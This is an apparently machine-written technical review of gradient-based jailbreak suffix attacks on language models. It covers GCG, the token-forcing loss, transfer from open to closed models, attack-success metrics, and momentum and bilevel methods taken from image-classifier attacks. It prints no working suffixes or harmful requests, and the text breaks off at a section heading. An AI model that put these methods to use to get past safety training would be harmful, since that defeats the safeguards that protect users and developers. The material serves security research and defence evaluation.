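# Momentum and transfer in optimisation-based jailbreak attacks on language models

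## What a transferable jailbreak attack is

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a role-play or a fictional frame around the request. Others come from a numerical search, in which a program appends a short string to the request, measures how the string shifts the model's output probabilities, swaps one piece of it for a better one and repeats, often for hundreds of steps. The finished string, called the suffix, usually looks like gibberish.

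Some suffixes also work on models that the search did not use. Researchers call this transfer, and they saw it in attacks on image classifiers long before they saw it in chatbots. Since 2024 several groups have tried to strengthen transfer in language models with techniques from the image-classifier research. The main ones are better starting points for the search and momentum, which guides the search with a running average of past gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that indicates which small changes to the input would improve the attack. A search that finishes sooner on one model does not necessarily produce suffixes that transfer better to another, so claims about speed and transfer need separate evidence.

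### Tokens, probabilities and safety training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed, numbered list called the vocabulary. The word "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole string is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

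A base model, which has only learned to predict large amounts of text, will continue harmful text as readily as any other. Developers then add safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual mixture of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and methods that learn from people's preferences between answers, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. These methods change the next-token probabilities so that a refusal becomes the likely reply to a harmful request. The harmful reply becomes improbable but stays possible, so an attacker can search for a prompt that produces it.

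*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) separates token-level attacks, which search over individual tokens, from prompt-level attacks, which people or other language models write as readable instructions. *SoK*, a survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists several methods that work at both levels, and finds that most published attacks are prompt-level and need no access to the model's internals. Momentum belongs to the token-level family because it needs a gradient to average.

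### The token-forcing loss

A search needs a number to push down. For most suffix attacks that number is the token-forcing loss. The attacker picks a target string, the opening words of an agreeable reply, and computes how improbable it is as the start of the model's answer. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used this loss in Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the suffix search on which most later methods build. In the notation of Najmuldeen and Mousavi, with q for the request, s for the suffix, ⊕ for joining them, and y* for a target string of M tokens, it reads:

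$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^{*} \mid q \oplus s) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p\left(y^{*}_{m} \mid q \oplus s,\ y^{*}_{1:m-1}\right)$$

In an example with invented probabilities, the target string has two tokens, "Sure" and "here". With the starting suffix, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02 as the first token of the reply, and "here" a probability of 0.50 if "Sure" comes before it. The probability of the target string is therefore 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01. Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 4.6, with 3.9 from "Sure" and 0.7 from "here". The search then swaps one token of the suffix, and the probabilities rise to 0.40 and 0.60. The target string now has a probability of 0.24, and the loss falls to about 1.4. If "Sure" had stayed at 0.02, raising "here" to 1 would have reduced the loss only to 3.9, so in this example a large reduction requires making "Sure" more likely.

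Even at a loss of 1.4, the model may refuse. If "I", the first word of many refusals, still has a probability of 0.45, software that always picks the most probable token will choose "I" over "Sure".

Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of a harmful answer, because targeting a complete answer would prescribe one wording where many would do and tie the suffix to a single request. They didn't target the first token alone, because a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely. Their target string therefore starts with agreement and then repeats the request.

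### From an agreeable opening to compliance

The loss is based on the assumption that a reply which begins by agreeing will go on to comply. Much of the evidence for this comes from Qi and colleagues. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained chat version of Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They then made the base version, which has no safety training, begin its replies with a stock refusal phrase. Harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, so a few opening words reproduced much of the effect of safety training. In the reverse test, they started the safety-trained model's reply with the first tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. As they increased the number of forced tokens, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

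Training seems to produce this pattern. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start. Common training methods also penalise large departures from the base model, as *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) points out, so a model can learn to refuse with little penalty by changing only the first few tokens of its replies. Qi and colleagues add that reinforcement learning scores replies the model itself produces. A model that already opens with refusals almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never trained to recover from one.

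Their measurements come from 2024, but the pattern persists. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats it as a known property of current models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that forced openings still work against recent open-weight models, though some reasoning models resist generic openings.

The bet also often fails. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on four models with 50 harmful requests and labelled 800 replies by hand. About nine in ten attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 seldom did, but after the agreeable opening it either stopped short of an answer or gave one that missed the request. In one published example, the reply opened as the attacker wanted and then gave gardening advice. Suffixes with a lower loss drew fewer outright refusals,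 but over 80% of attacks still failed because incomplete or off-target answers replaced the refusals. Writing the target string directly into the reply, which reduces the loss to zero, did not help much either.

These findings are more compatible with those of Qi and colleagues than they appear. Qi and colleagues forced the first tokens of harmful answers, while Zhu and colleagues forced a generic phrase of agreement and counted incomplete or unfaithful answers as failures. Several tokens of harmful content probably make a model more likely to continue with a harmful answer than a phrase of agreement does.

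The loss can also mislead in other ways. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) sets aside a class of failed attacks in which the reply agrees to help and then refuses in the next sentence. It also reports that many GCG suffixes raised the success rate even when the experimenters had already forced the reply to open with agreement, so those suffixes did more than produce that opening. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports successful attacks whose harmful replies did not resemble the target string at all. A method's success rate therefore still needs measuring, even when the method lowers the loss faster.

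### Source and target models, transfer and universality

The source model, also called the surrogate, is the model whose gradients or outputs guide the search. The target model, a term unrelated to the target string, is the model on which the attacker tries the finished suffix. The attack has transferred if the source and target models are different and the unchanged suffix still works on the target model.

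An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only send text and read replies. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) places grey-box access between the two, where the attacker sees partial signals such as the log-probabilities of output tokens. A typical transfer attack uses white-box access to the source model and black-box access to the target model.

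Universality is a separate property from transfer. A suffix is universal if it succeeds on many different requests. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) uses "intra-model transfer" when a suffix carries over to new requests on the same model, and "inter-model transfer" when it carries over to another model. Below, "transfer" means only transfer between models. The table uses invented counts to show the difference between the two properties.

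| Toy suffix | Successes on the source model | Successes on the target model | Universal? | Transfers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 of 100 requests | 0 of 100 | Yes | No |
| B | 1 of 100, the request it was optimised on | 1 of 100, the same request | No | Yes |
| C | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | Yes | Yes, in part |

The first GCG experiments suggest that a suffix can work on many requests to one model but fail on another model. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests against the open model Vicuna-7B, and it succeeded on 98% of 100 requests that the search had not used. Suffixes that they optimised on two Vicuna models had a 0.0% success rate on Anthropic's Claude 2. Because these were different suffixes, the results don't prove that any single suffix behaved both ways.

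Some suffixes are more universal than others. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimised 1,200 suffixes for the small model Gemma2-2B, each on a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most succeeded on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest succeeded on 20–60%.

Xu and colleagues measure transfer with a ratio, the success rate on the target model divided by the success rate on the source model. Suffix C has a ratio of 60/90, or about 0.67. Suffix B has a ratio of 1 even though it works on only one request, so the ratio is hard to interpret without the two success rates.

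### How researchers count successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which a judge counts the attack as successful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version for n requests with up to K replies each. J is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and y with the subscript i,t is the reply to request i on attempt t:

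$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{i,t}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } t \le K\,\right]$$

An attack that is allowed more attempts can reach a much higher ASR without being more likely to succeed on each one. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%.

The simplest judge checks each reply against a list of refusal phrases and counts it as a success if none appears, even if the reply doesn't answer the request. A classifier trained on labelled or ranked examples instead gives each reply a score, and the experimenter sets the threshold for success.

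A more recent kind of judge is a general language model with written scoring instructions. Nguyen and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-30B the published StrongREJECT instructions, under which a refusal scores zero. Any other reply gets one mark from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and another for how convincing it is. The score is the sum of the two marks minus 2, divided by 8. A reply with marks of 4 and 3 scores 5/8, or 0.625, which is above the study's threshold of 0.5.

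Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers mostly use them to check automated judges. Ball and colleagues report 98.65% agreement between their language-model judge and people, but other comparisons have found that some judges badly inflate success rates.

An ASR also needs a no-attack baseline, which is the success rate of the plain requests without a suffix. In the 2023 GCG experiments this was 1.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.0% for GPT-4, but it can be much higher. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Vicuna-7B, the "success" rate was 30% when judged by refusal phrases, 4% by a trained classifier and 24% by a language model. If an attack scored 40% with that language-model judge, it would have added only 16 percentage points to the baseline.

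Subtraction is a rough correction, since a suffix can also turn an answered request into a refused one. When Ball and colleagues map which suffixes work on which requests, they instead leave out every request the model already answers without a suffix. The baseline should also get as many tries as the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times, the language-model judge labelled at least one response a success for half of the requests.

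### Why developers and outside researchers study transfer

Anyone can download an open model and compute its gradients. Companies with closed models keep the weights private, so an attacker cannot run a gradient search like GCG directly on those models. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead optimises a suffix on an open model and sends it to the closed one as ordinary text.

A developer of a closed model therefore has to defend against suffixes built on models it does not control. For this reason, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of defences, includes prompts optimised on other models even though it assumes an attacker without access to the model's internals. However, as Struppek and colleagues note, operators of closed models can put extra filters around the input and output, whereas anyone who runs an open model locally can switch such filters off. A suffix that works on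 an unfiltered open model may therefore have to get past a closed model's filters as well as its safety training.

Researchers who cannot inspect a closed model can use transfer to learn about its weaknesses. If a suffix built on one model works on another, the two probably share a weakness. Xu and colleagues regard such shared weaknesses as a systemic risk, and weaknesses confined to a few models as easier to fix. They distinguish the two with an index, calculated by squaring each model's share of an attack's total success across the models tested and adding the squares. An attack that works on only one of four models scores 1, and an attack that works equally well on all four scores 0.25. The index does not measure how often an attack works, so one that succeeds on only 1% of requests to each of the four models also scores 0.25.

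## Momentum and bilevel initialisation in attacks on image classifiers, 2014–2026

Image classifiers assign each image one label from a fixed list. An attacker can often change the label by altering the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change a perturbation. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports adversarial examples for every network tested. It also reports an early case of transfer, in which a relatively large fraction of the examples built for one network fooled others that had different numbers of layers, different initial weights or entirely separate training images.

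Success is easier to measure for attacks on image classifiers than for jailbreaks. If experimenters use only images that the model labels correctly, the success rate without an attack is zero. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. The results below are for untargeted attacks unless the text says otherwise.

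### One step or many

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which builds an adversarial example in one step:

$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and J is the loss, which rises as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. The sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. FGSM moves every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. A maxout network in the 2014 paper mislabelled 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

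The paper's explanation was that networks behave almost linearly. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) sets out the argument. A linear model's score is a sum of its input values weighted by w, so a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from η = ε sign(w). Suppose a model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.05. The sign step changes the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5, whereas random signs would typically change it by about 0.05 because most of the changes cancel.

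Real networks are less linear than this. The networks in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) were linear only within separate regions of the input space. Original images and their FGSM versions lay in different regions, and the networks were less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. If a network were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, so neither extra steps nor momentum would make a difference.

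The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes T small steps of size α = ε/T and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{*}_{t+1} = x^{*}_{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x^{*}_{t}, y)\right), \qquad x^{*}_0 = x$$

A close relative, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random perturbation and clips any value that strays outside the limit.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that multi-step attacks, though stronger on the source model, transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones. They recommended single-step attacks for black-box use.

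Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, measured the same problem and proposed a remedy, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). They used 1,000 ImageNet images that all seven of their classifiers labelled correctly. They set ε to 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 and ran both iterative attacks for ten steps. The table shows the percentage of images that each model mislabelled when Inception-v3 was the source model.

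| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM, ten steps with momentum | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

The four models without special defences form 12 pairs of source and target. I-FGSM, which iterates without momentum, transferred worse than the single-step attack in ten of them. The exceptions were attacks on Inception-v3 from the related models Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, beat both other methods in all 12 pairs and more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate in ten.

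### How momentum enters the attack

With momentum, past gradients help to steer each step, much as a heavy ball keeps rolling through small dips and bumps. MI-FGSM starts with an accumulated gradient g of zero and repeats two updates:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{*}_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x^{*}_t, y) \rVert_1}$$

$$x^{*}_{t+1} = x^{*}_{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

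The first update divides the current gradient by the sum of its absolute values, because gradients differ greatly in size from one iteration to the next. It then multiplies the earlier total by the decay factor μ and adds the normalised gradient. With μ = 0.5, the latest gradient counts fully, the one before it counts half and the one before that a quarter. With μ = 1, all of them count equally, and with μ = 0, the method is the same as I-FGSM. The second update moves each pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign of its total. Because this update uses only the sign, averaging the total over the number of steps would not change the result.

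The table below shows three iterations for an invented image with two pixel values, with α = 1 and μ = 1. For simplicity, it uses the same gradients for both attacks, although in practice the gradients would diverge once the attacks took different steps.

| Iteration | Gradient | After division | Accumulated g | I-FGSM step | MI-FGSM step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) |
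| 2 | (0.09, −0.01) | (0.9, −0.1) | (1.5, 0.3) | (+1, −1) | (+1, +1) |
| 3 | (−2, 6) | (−0.25, 0.75) | (1.25, 1.05) | (−1, +1) | (+1, +1) |

I-FGSM reverses direction twice and ends with a total change of (1, 1), while MI-FGSM never reverses and ends at (3, 3). If MI-FGSM did not divide each gradient by its norm, the tiny second gradient would have had almost no influence on the running total of gradients.

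Dong and colleagues tried values of μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Transfer from Inception-v3 peaked at around μ = 1 and fell at higher values, which give older gradients more weight than recent ones.

### Why momentum might improve transfer

Dong and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting. Different classifiers learn similar boundaries between labels, which is why adversarial examples transfer, but each also has small regions where it alone makes mistakes. An attack that always follows the current gradient can get stuck in such a region, at a poor local maximum of the loss, and produce an example that fools the source model and few others. Accumulating gradients makes the direction steadier and may carry the attack past these regions. Dong and colleagues compare this to training a model, where momentum often improves results on new data.

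Two of their measurements fit this account. As they raised the number of steps from one to ten, the transfer of I-FGSM gradually declined while that of MI-FGSM stayed high. Successive perturbations also pointed in more similar directions with momentum.

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) later gave a mathematical account of the overfitting. It compares one large step with many small steps of the same total size. The many-step attack produces larger interactions, so the effect of changing one part of the image depends more on the changes elsewhere. It also puts more weight on the directions in which the source model's loss curves most sharply. Combinations of changes that rely on one model's curvature are less likely to work on another model.

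Dong and colleagues briefly mention another, simpler explanation. The limit ε applies to each pixel value separately. An attack that keeps reversing direction leaves many values well short of the limit, while a steadier attack pushes more of them to it, as in the toy example. Attacks with momentum might therefore transfer better partly because they change the image more in total.

More recent results are consistent with this. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, attacked ResNet-34 and tested the images on Inception-v3. Momentum raised the success rate from 20.6% to 36.8%. It also raised the Fréchet Inception Distance (a measure of how far the altered images depart from the originals) from 11.7 to 30.3, even though both attacks had the same limit on how much they could change each pixel value.

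Momentum also helped when Dong and colleagues limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of each value. But each of the T steps had a length of ε/T, so only an attack that moved in a straight line could reach the limit, and the attack with momentum, which was steadier, again made the larger change. Separating the two explanations would require comparing attacks whose finished perturbations are equally large.

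### Attacking several source models at once

Momentum was half of the 2017 proposal. The other half was an ensemble, a group of source models attacked together, on the reasoning that an image which fools several models is more likely to fool another. Dong and colleagues combined the models through their logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. For K models with weights w that add up to 1, the combined logits are

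$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x)$$

The attack then computes a single loss from the models' averaged logits and follows its gradient. In every comparison, attacks that averaged logits transferred better than those that averaged probabilities or losses.

They attacked three of the four undefended models together and kept the fourth as the target. The first two columns give the success rate for the best single source model, and the last two give the rate for the ensemble of three.

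| Target model | Best single source, I-FGSM | Best single source, MI-FGSM | Ensemble, I-FGSM | Ensemble, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 37.8 | 69.8 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| Inception-v4 | 22.8 | 62.1 | 61.0 | 81.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 24.7 | 54.9 | 54.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 22.8 | 50.6 | 43.5 | 69.6 |

For three of the four targets, using three source models without momentum worked about as well as adding momentum to the best single source model. Combining the two techniques worked better than either alone. Any method that uses extra models therefore needs to be compared with an attack that has access to the same models.

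Defended models were harder to fool. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes a defence that trains a classifier on adversarial examples built from other models, and Dong and colleagues tested their attack on three classifiers trained this way. MI-FGSM images made using Inception-v3 alone fooled them 7.8% to 15.2% of the time. Using an ensemble of the other six models raised this to between 23.3% and 40.3%, compared with 9.9% to 18.7% for the same ensemble without momentum. However, each ensemble included the other two defended models and an undefended version of the target, so the attacker had access to models similar to the target.

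The method won both attack contests at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. The winning untargeted entry used momentum on an ensemble of eight models, so its win is evidence for the combination rather than for momentum alone.

### Later forms of momentum

Researchers then changed which gradients go into the total. The Nesterov version, NI-FGSM, first moves ahead in the direction of the accumulated gradient and measures the new gradient there:

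$$x^{\mathrm{nes}}_t = x^{*}_t + \alpha \cdot g_t$$

The rest of the update is the same as in MI-FGSM. The variance-tuned version, VMI-FGSM, also samples gradients at random points near the current image and uses them to correct the current gradient. Spatial momentum combines gradients from earlier iterations with gradients from several altered copies of the image within one iteration.

Tao and colleagues tested attacks with ResNet-34 as the source and Inception-v3 as the target. MI-FGSM had a success rate of 36.8%, the Nesterov version 38.1% and the variance-tuned version 48.4%. The strongest existing method they tested, neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS), reached 62.8%, but it took 288 seconds, compared with 21 for MI-FGSM. Some of the progress since 2017 has therefore come from using more computation on each image.

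Their own method, AdaMI, replaces the sign step. It keeps a running average v of the squared momentum for each pixel value i, with a weight β on the past:

$$v_{t+1,i} = \beta\, v_{t,i} + (1-\beta)\,(g_{t+1,i})^2$$

It then divides each component of the momentum by the square root of v, after adding a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If β is 0, each component is divided by its own size, so only its sign remains and the step has the same direction as in MI-FGSM. With a larger β, a pixel value whose momentum has recently shrunk changes less than the others.

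The gains were small. On Inception-v3, AdaMI raised the success rate from 36.8% to 38.4%, or 16 more images out of 1,000. The same change raised VMI-FGSM's rate from 48.4% to 49.0% and NCS's from 62.8% to 64.5%, but it slightly reduced another variant's transfer to two of its seven targets. Tao and colleagues chose β partly for transfer, so some of these differences may come from tuning. They describe the improvement as marginal in certain cases.

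Tao and colleagues also prove that AdaMI converges, assuming the loss is concave, meaning it has no separate local peaks. The proof concerns the loss on the source model, and they note that transfer also depends on factors other than how well the attack optimises this loss.

### BETAK: learning where to start

The methods described so far start from the original image or a random perturbation. *Advancing Generalized Transfer Attack with Initialization Derived Bilevel Optimization* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduces BETAK, which instead searches for a starting perturbation that leads to better transfer. BETAK uses bilevel optimisation, in which an outer problem depends on the solution of an inner one.

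The inner problem is an ordinary attack on the source model. It begins at a starting perturbation δ and takes K steps up the gradient of the source loss L. After each step, an operation written Π pulls the perturbation φ back inside the allowed limit:

$$\phi_0 = \delta, \qquad \phi_{k+1} = \Pi\left(\phi_k + \alpha \nabla_{\phi} L(\phi_k)\right)$$

These steps leave out the sign function because it is flat almost everywhere and would hide how the gradients along the path depend on the starting point.

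The outer problem asks which δ makes the finished perturbation work on other models. The attacker cannot use the real target models, so BETAK substitutes one or more known models, called pseudo-victims. Writing P for their average loss, the outer problem is to choose δ so that P(φ_K) is as high as possible. This requires the hyper-gradient, which describes how P at the end of the attack responds to a change at the start. By the chain rule it is

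$$\nabla_{\delta} P(\phi_K) = \left(\frac{\partial \phi_K}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\phi} P(\phi_K)$$

The first factor measures how far the attack's end point moves when its starting point moves, and the second measures how the pseudo-victims' loss changes at that end point. BETAK shifts δ slightly in the direction of the hyper-gradient's sign, runs the inner attack again and repeats. After the outer search, the attacker runs a normal attack on the source model, starting from the δ found by the search.

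As an example with a single number, suppose the source loss is highest at 2, the pseudo-victim's loss is highest at 3, and each inner step covers half the remaining distance to 2. Two steps from 0 lead to 1 and then 1.5, while two steps from 1 lead to 1.5 and then 1.75, which is closer to 3. Moving the start by 1 moved the end by 0.25, so the first factor is 0.25. After many more steps, both attacks would end at 2 and the start would no longer matter. In a real network the loss has many local peaks, so the start can also determine which one the attack climbs.

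Computing the first factor requires tracing the calculation back through every inner step, which is slow and takes a lot of memory. To shorten this, BETAK uses a truncation rule that finds which of the K steps has the lowest pseudo-victim loss, meaning that the attack fools the pseudo-victims least, and computes the hyper-gradient from there. In the example, the first step is further from 3 than the second, so BETAK would trace back through one step instead of two. Improving the worst point on the path also supports the paper's proof that the outer search settles at a stationary point, where small changes to δ bring no further improvement. The rule made little difference to success with ten inner steps, but with 20, leaving it out weakened the attack on some targets.

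The headline result is a 53.41% relative increase in success rate against a defended Inception-ResNet-v2, from 18.20% to 27.92%, or 9.72 percentage points. The baseline is the strongest in the same group of tests, and combines an attack called SSA with BPA, a method that changes how gradients pass back through the source model.

The baseline also used gradients from ResNet-50 alone, while BETAK used ResNet-50 and two pseudo-victims, Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. Inception-ResNet-v2 is the undefended version of the headline target. The main comparison includes no ensemble attack using the same three models, so it does not show whether the bilevel method or the additional models produced the gain.

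Liu and colleagues did test each pseudo-victim separately, using PGD with BPA as the baseline. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Target model | Baseline | With Inception-v3 | With Inception-ResNet-v2 | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended Inception-ResNet-v2 | 12.40 | 14.08 | 16.82 | 17.60 |
| Defended Inception-v3 (first of two) | 22.72 | 26.84 | 30.08 | 30.80 |
| PNASNet | 32.52 | 36.66 | 41.94 | 42.48 |
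| DenseNet | 70.70 | 72.56 | 74.58 | 74.68 |

A close relationship between the pseudo-victim and the victim does not fully explain the benefit. The defended Inception-v3 was easier to fool with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the pseudo-victim than with its own undefended version, and transfer to PNASNet and DenseNet also improved. But the benefit depended heavily on which extra model the attacker had, and it shrank when the underlying attack was stronger. With VMI-FGSM and BPA as the baseline, BETAK raised the success rate on DenseNet only from 85.44% to 85.54%.

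### The bilevel-minimax attack of 2026

In August 2026 the lead author of BETAK and two colleagues published a successor. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, keep the search for a starting perturbation and also let the source model change during that search. They call the method BMAT. Its inner problem has two opposing parts:

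$$\max_{\phi} \min_{\omega} \left[ L(\phi, \omega) + \tau L(0, \omega) \right]$$

BMAT updates the perturbation φ to raise the source model's loss and the model's weights ω to lower it. The second term, weighted by τ, keeps the model accurate on the unaltered image. As the weights adapt, perturbations that exploit quirks of the original weights should lose their effect, leaving perturbations that depend on more widely shared features. BMAT restores the original weights before each new round.

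For the outer problem, BMAT estimates the hyper-gradient by solving a system of linear equations at the end of the inner attack, which saves memory because it doesn't have to trace back through every inner step. The formula assumes that the inner attack has reached an optimum, but in practice the attack stops after a few steps, so the result is an approximation. In a test where every attack could compute 40 gradients, BMAT needed 7.9 GB of memory and BETAK 22.7 GB. BMAT's average success rate was 15.0%, compared with 12.1% for BETAK and 8.0% for PGD. PGD had scored 8.2% with only ten gradients, so, as in 2016, more iterations on one source model did not improve transfer.

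The paper proposes reusing the source model to guide the outer search, so that the attacker needs no other model, but its main experiments use Inception-v3 as an extra model. A separate test replaces Inception-v3 with copies of the source model with randomly varied weights. In that test, the average success rate over ten targets rose from 13.4% with PGD to 18.9% with BMAT. Almost half of that increase came from one target, MobileNet, where the rate rose from 36.6% to 63.2%. On ViT, a transformer, it rose from 4.22% to 4.28%.

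The varied weights probably account for part of the improvement. PGD combined with MBA, the earlier method from which the weight sampling comes, averaged 16.4% on the same targets and reached 57.2% on MobileNet. In a separate comparison using a stronger base attack with momentum, BMAT averaged 49.3% with only the source model and 49.4% when it also used Inception-v3. This is better evidence than BETAK's that a learned start can help without a second model, though the benefit varies widely between targets.

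A test on image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, measured the effects of the learned start and the changing weights separately. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, so a lower score means a stronger attack. With a convolutional network as the source, adding a learned start to a momentum attack lowered the score of UPerNet, another convolutional network, from 3.57 to 2.40, but slightly raised the score of the transformer Setr, from 38.75 to 40.07. A learned start can therefore help an attack on models similar to the source and hinder it on less similar ones. Letting the weights change as well lowered Setr's score to 38.35 but raised UPerNet's to 2.74.

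### Momentum in targeted attacks

Momentum looks less promising when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. In the BETAK paper's targeted tests, with ResNet-50 as the source, PGD succeeded on DenseNet for 4.48% of images and MI-FGSM, which uses momentum, for 2.06%. Momentum lowered the success rate on eight of the nine target models and left it unchanged, at 0.02%, on the ninth. When Liu and colleagues added BPA to both attacks, the momentum version did worse on all nine. In the paper's untargeted tests, momentum raised the success rate on DenseNet from 36.86% to 51.50%.

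The reason is unclear. The targeted attacks ran for 300 iterations instead of ten, and if μ stayed at its usual value of 1, the accumulated total would have included hundreds of outdated gradients. A smaller μ might have done better. Dong and colleagues won the targeted contest in 2017 with momentum, though they used an ensemble and no more than 40 iterations.

Suffix attacks on language models that use the token-forcing loss are also targeted. The well-known rise from 22.8% to 48.8% came from untargeted attacks, so it is weak evidence that better transfer would come from MAC, the 2024 method that added momentum to the suffix search.

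## The greedy coordinate gradient attack and its first transfer results, 2023–2024

Attacks on images change each pixel value only slightly, and the gradient predicts the change in loss well over such small steps. Small steps aren't possible in a suffix, because the attacker can only keep a token or replace it with another, and neighbouring entries in the vocabulary need not be similar.

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers. An attacker who has the weights can adjust these vectors continuously, like the pixel values of an image, and Zou and colleagues found such attacks almost trivial to build. However, the adjusted vectors usually don't match any token, so they can't be entered into public chatbots, which accept only text. Two earlier methods tried to get around this. PEZ adjusts the embeddings but keeps rounding them to real tokens, while GBDA optimises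 a smooth probability distribution over tokens. Zou and colleagues tried to use each method to make two chat models output 100 exact strings, and neither method produced any of them.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

HotFlip, a 2017 attack on text classifiers, swaps whole tokens and uses the gradient to estimate what each swap would do. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, built on this idea. If a is the current token, b is a possible replacement and w stands for their embeddings, the estimated change in the loss L is

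$$L(b) - L(a) \approx (w_b - w_a)^{\top}\, \nabla_{w_a} L$$

The formula assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from the old embedding to the new one. A single gradient yields an estimate for every token in the vocabulary, and computing them all takes less work than running the model again.

Wallace and colleagues searched for short strings that would cause the same error on any input. Three words placed before positive film reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also tried an early form of multi-model attack, averaging the gradients of two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding one of the resulting words to the second sentence reduced a third model's accuracy by about 90 percentage points on average when that sentence followed from the first, but by only 19 points when it contradicted the first. The words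 matched known biases in the training data, so the three models had probably learned the same shortcuts.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) adapted the search to find prompts that reveal what a model has learned. It works on one position in the prompt at a time. It uses the gradient to shortlist the k most promising tokens, runs the model with each of them and keeps the one that performs best. GCG follows the same procedure but considers every position in the suffix at once.

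### One step of GCG

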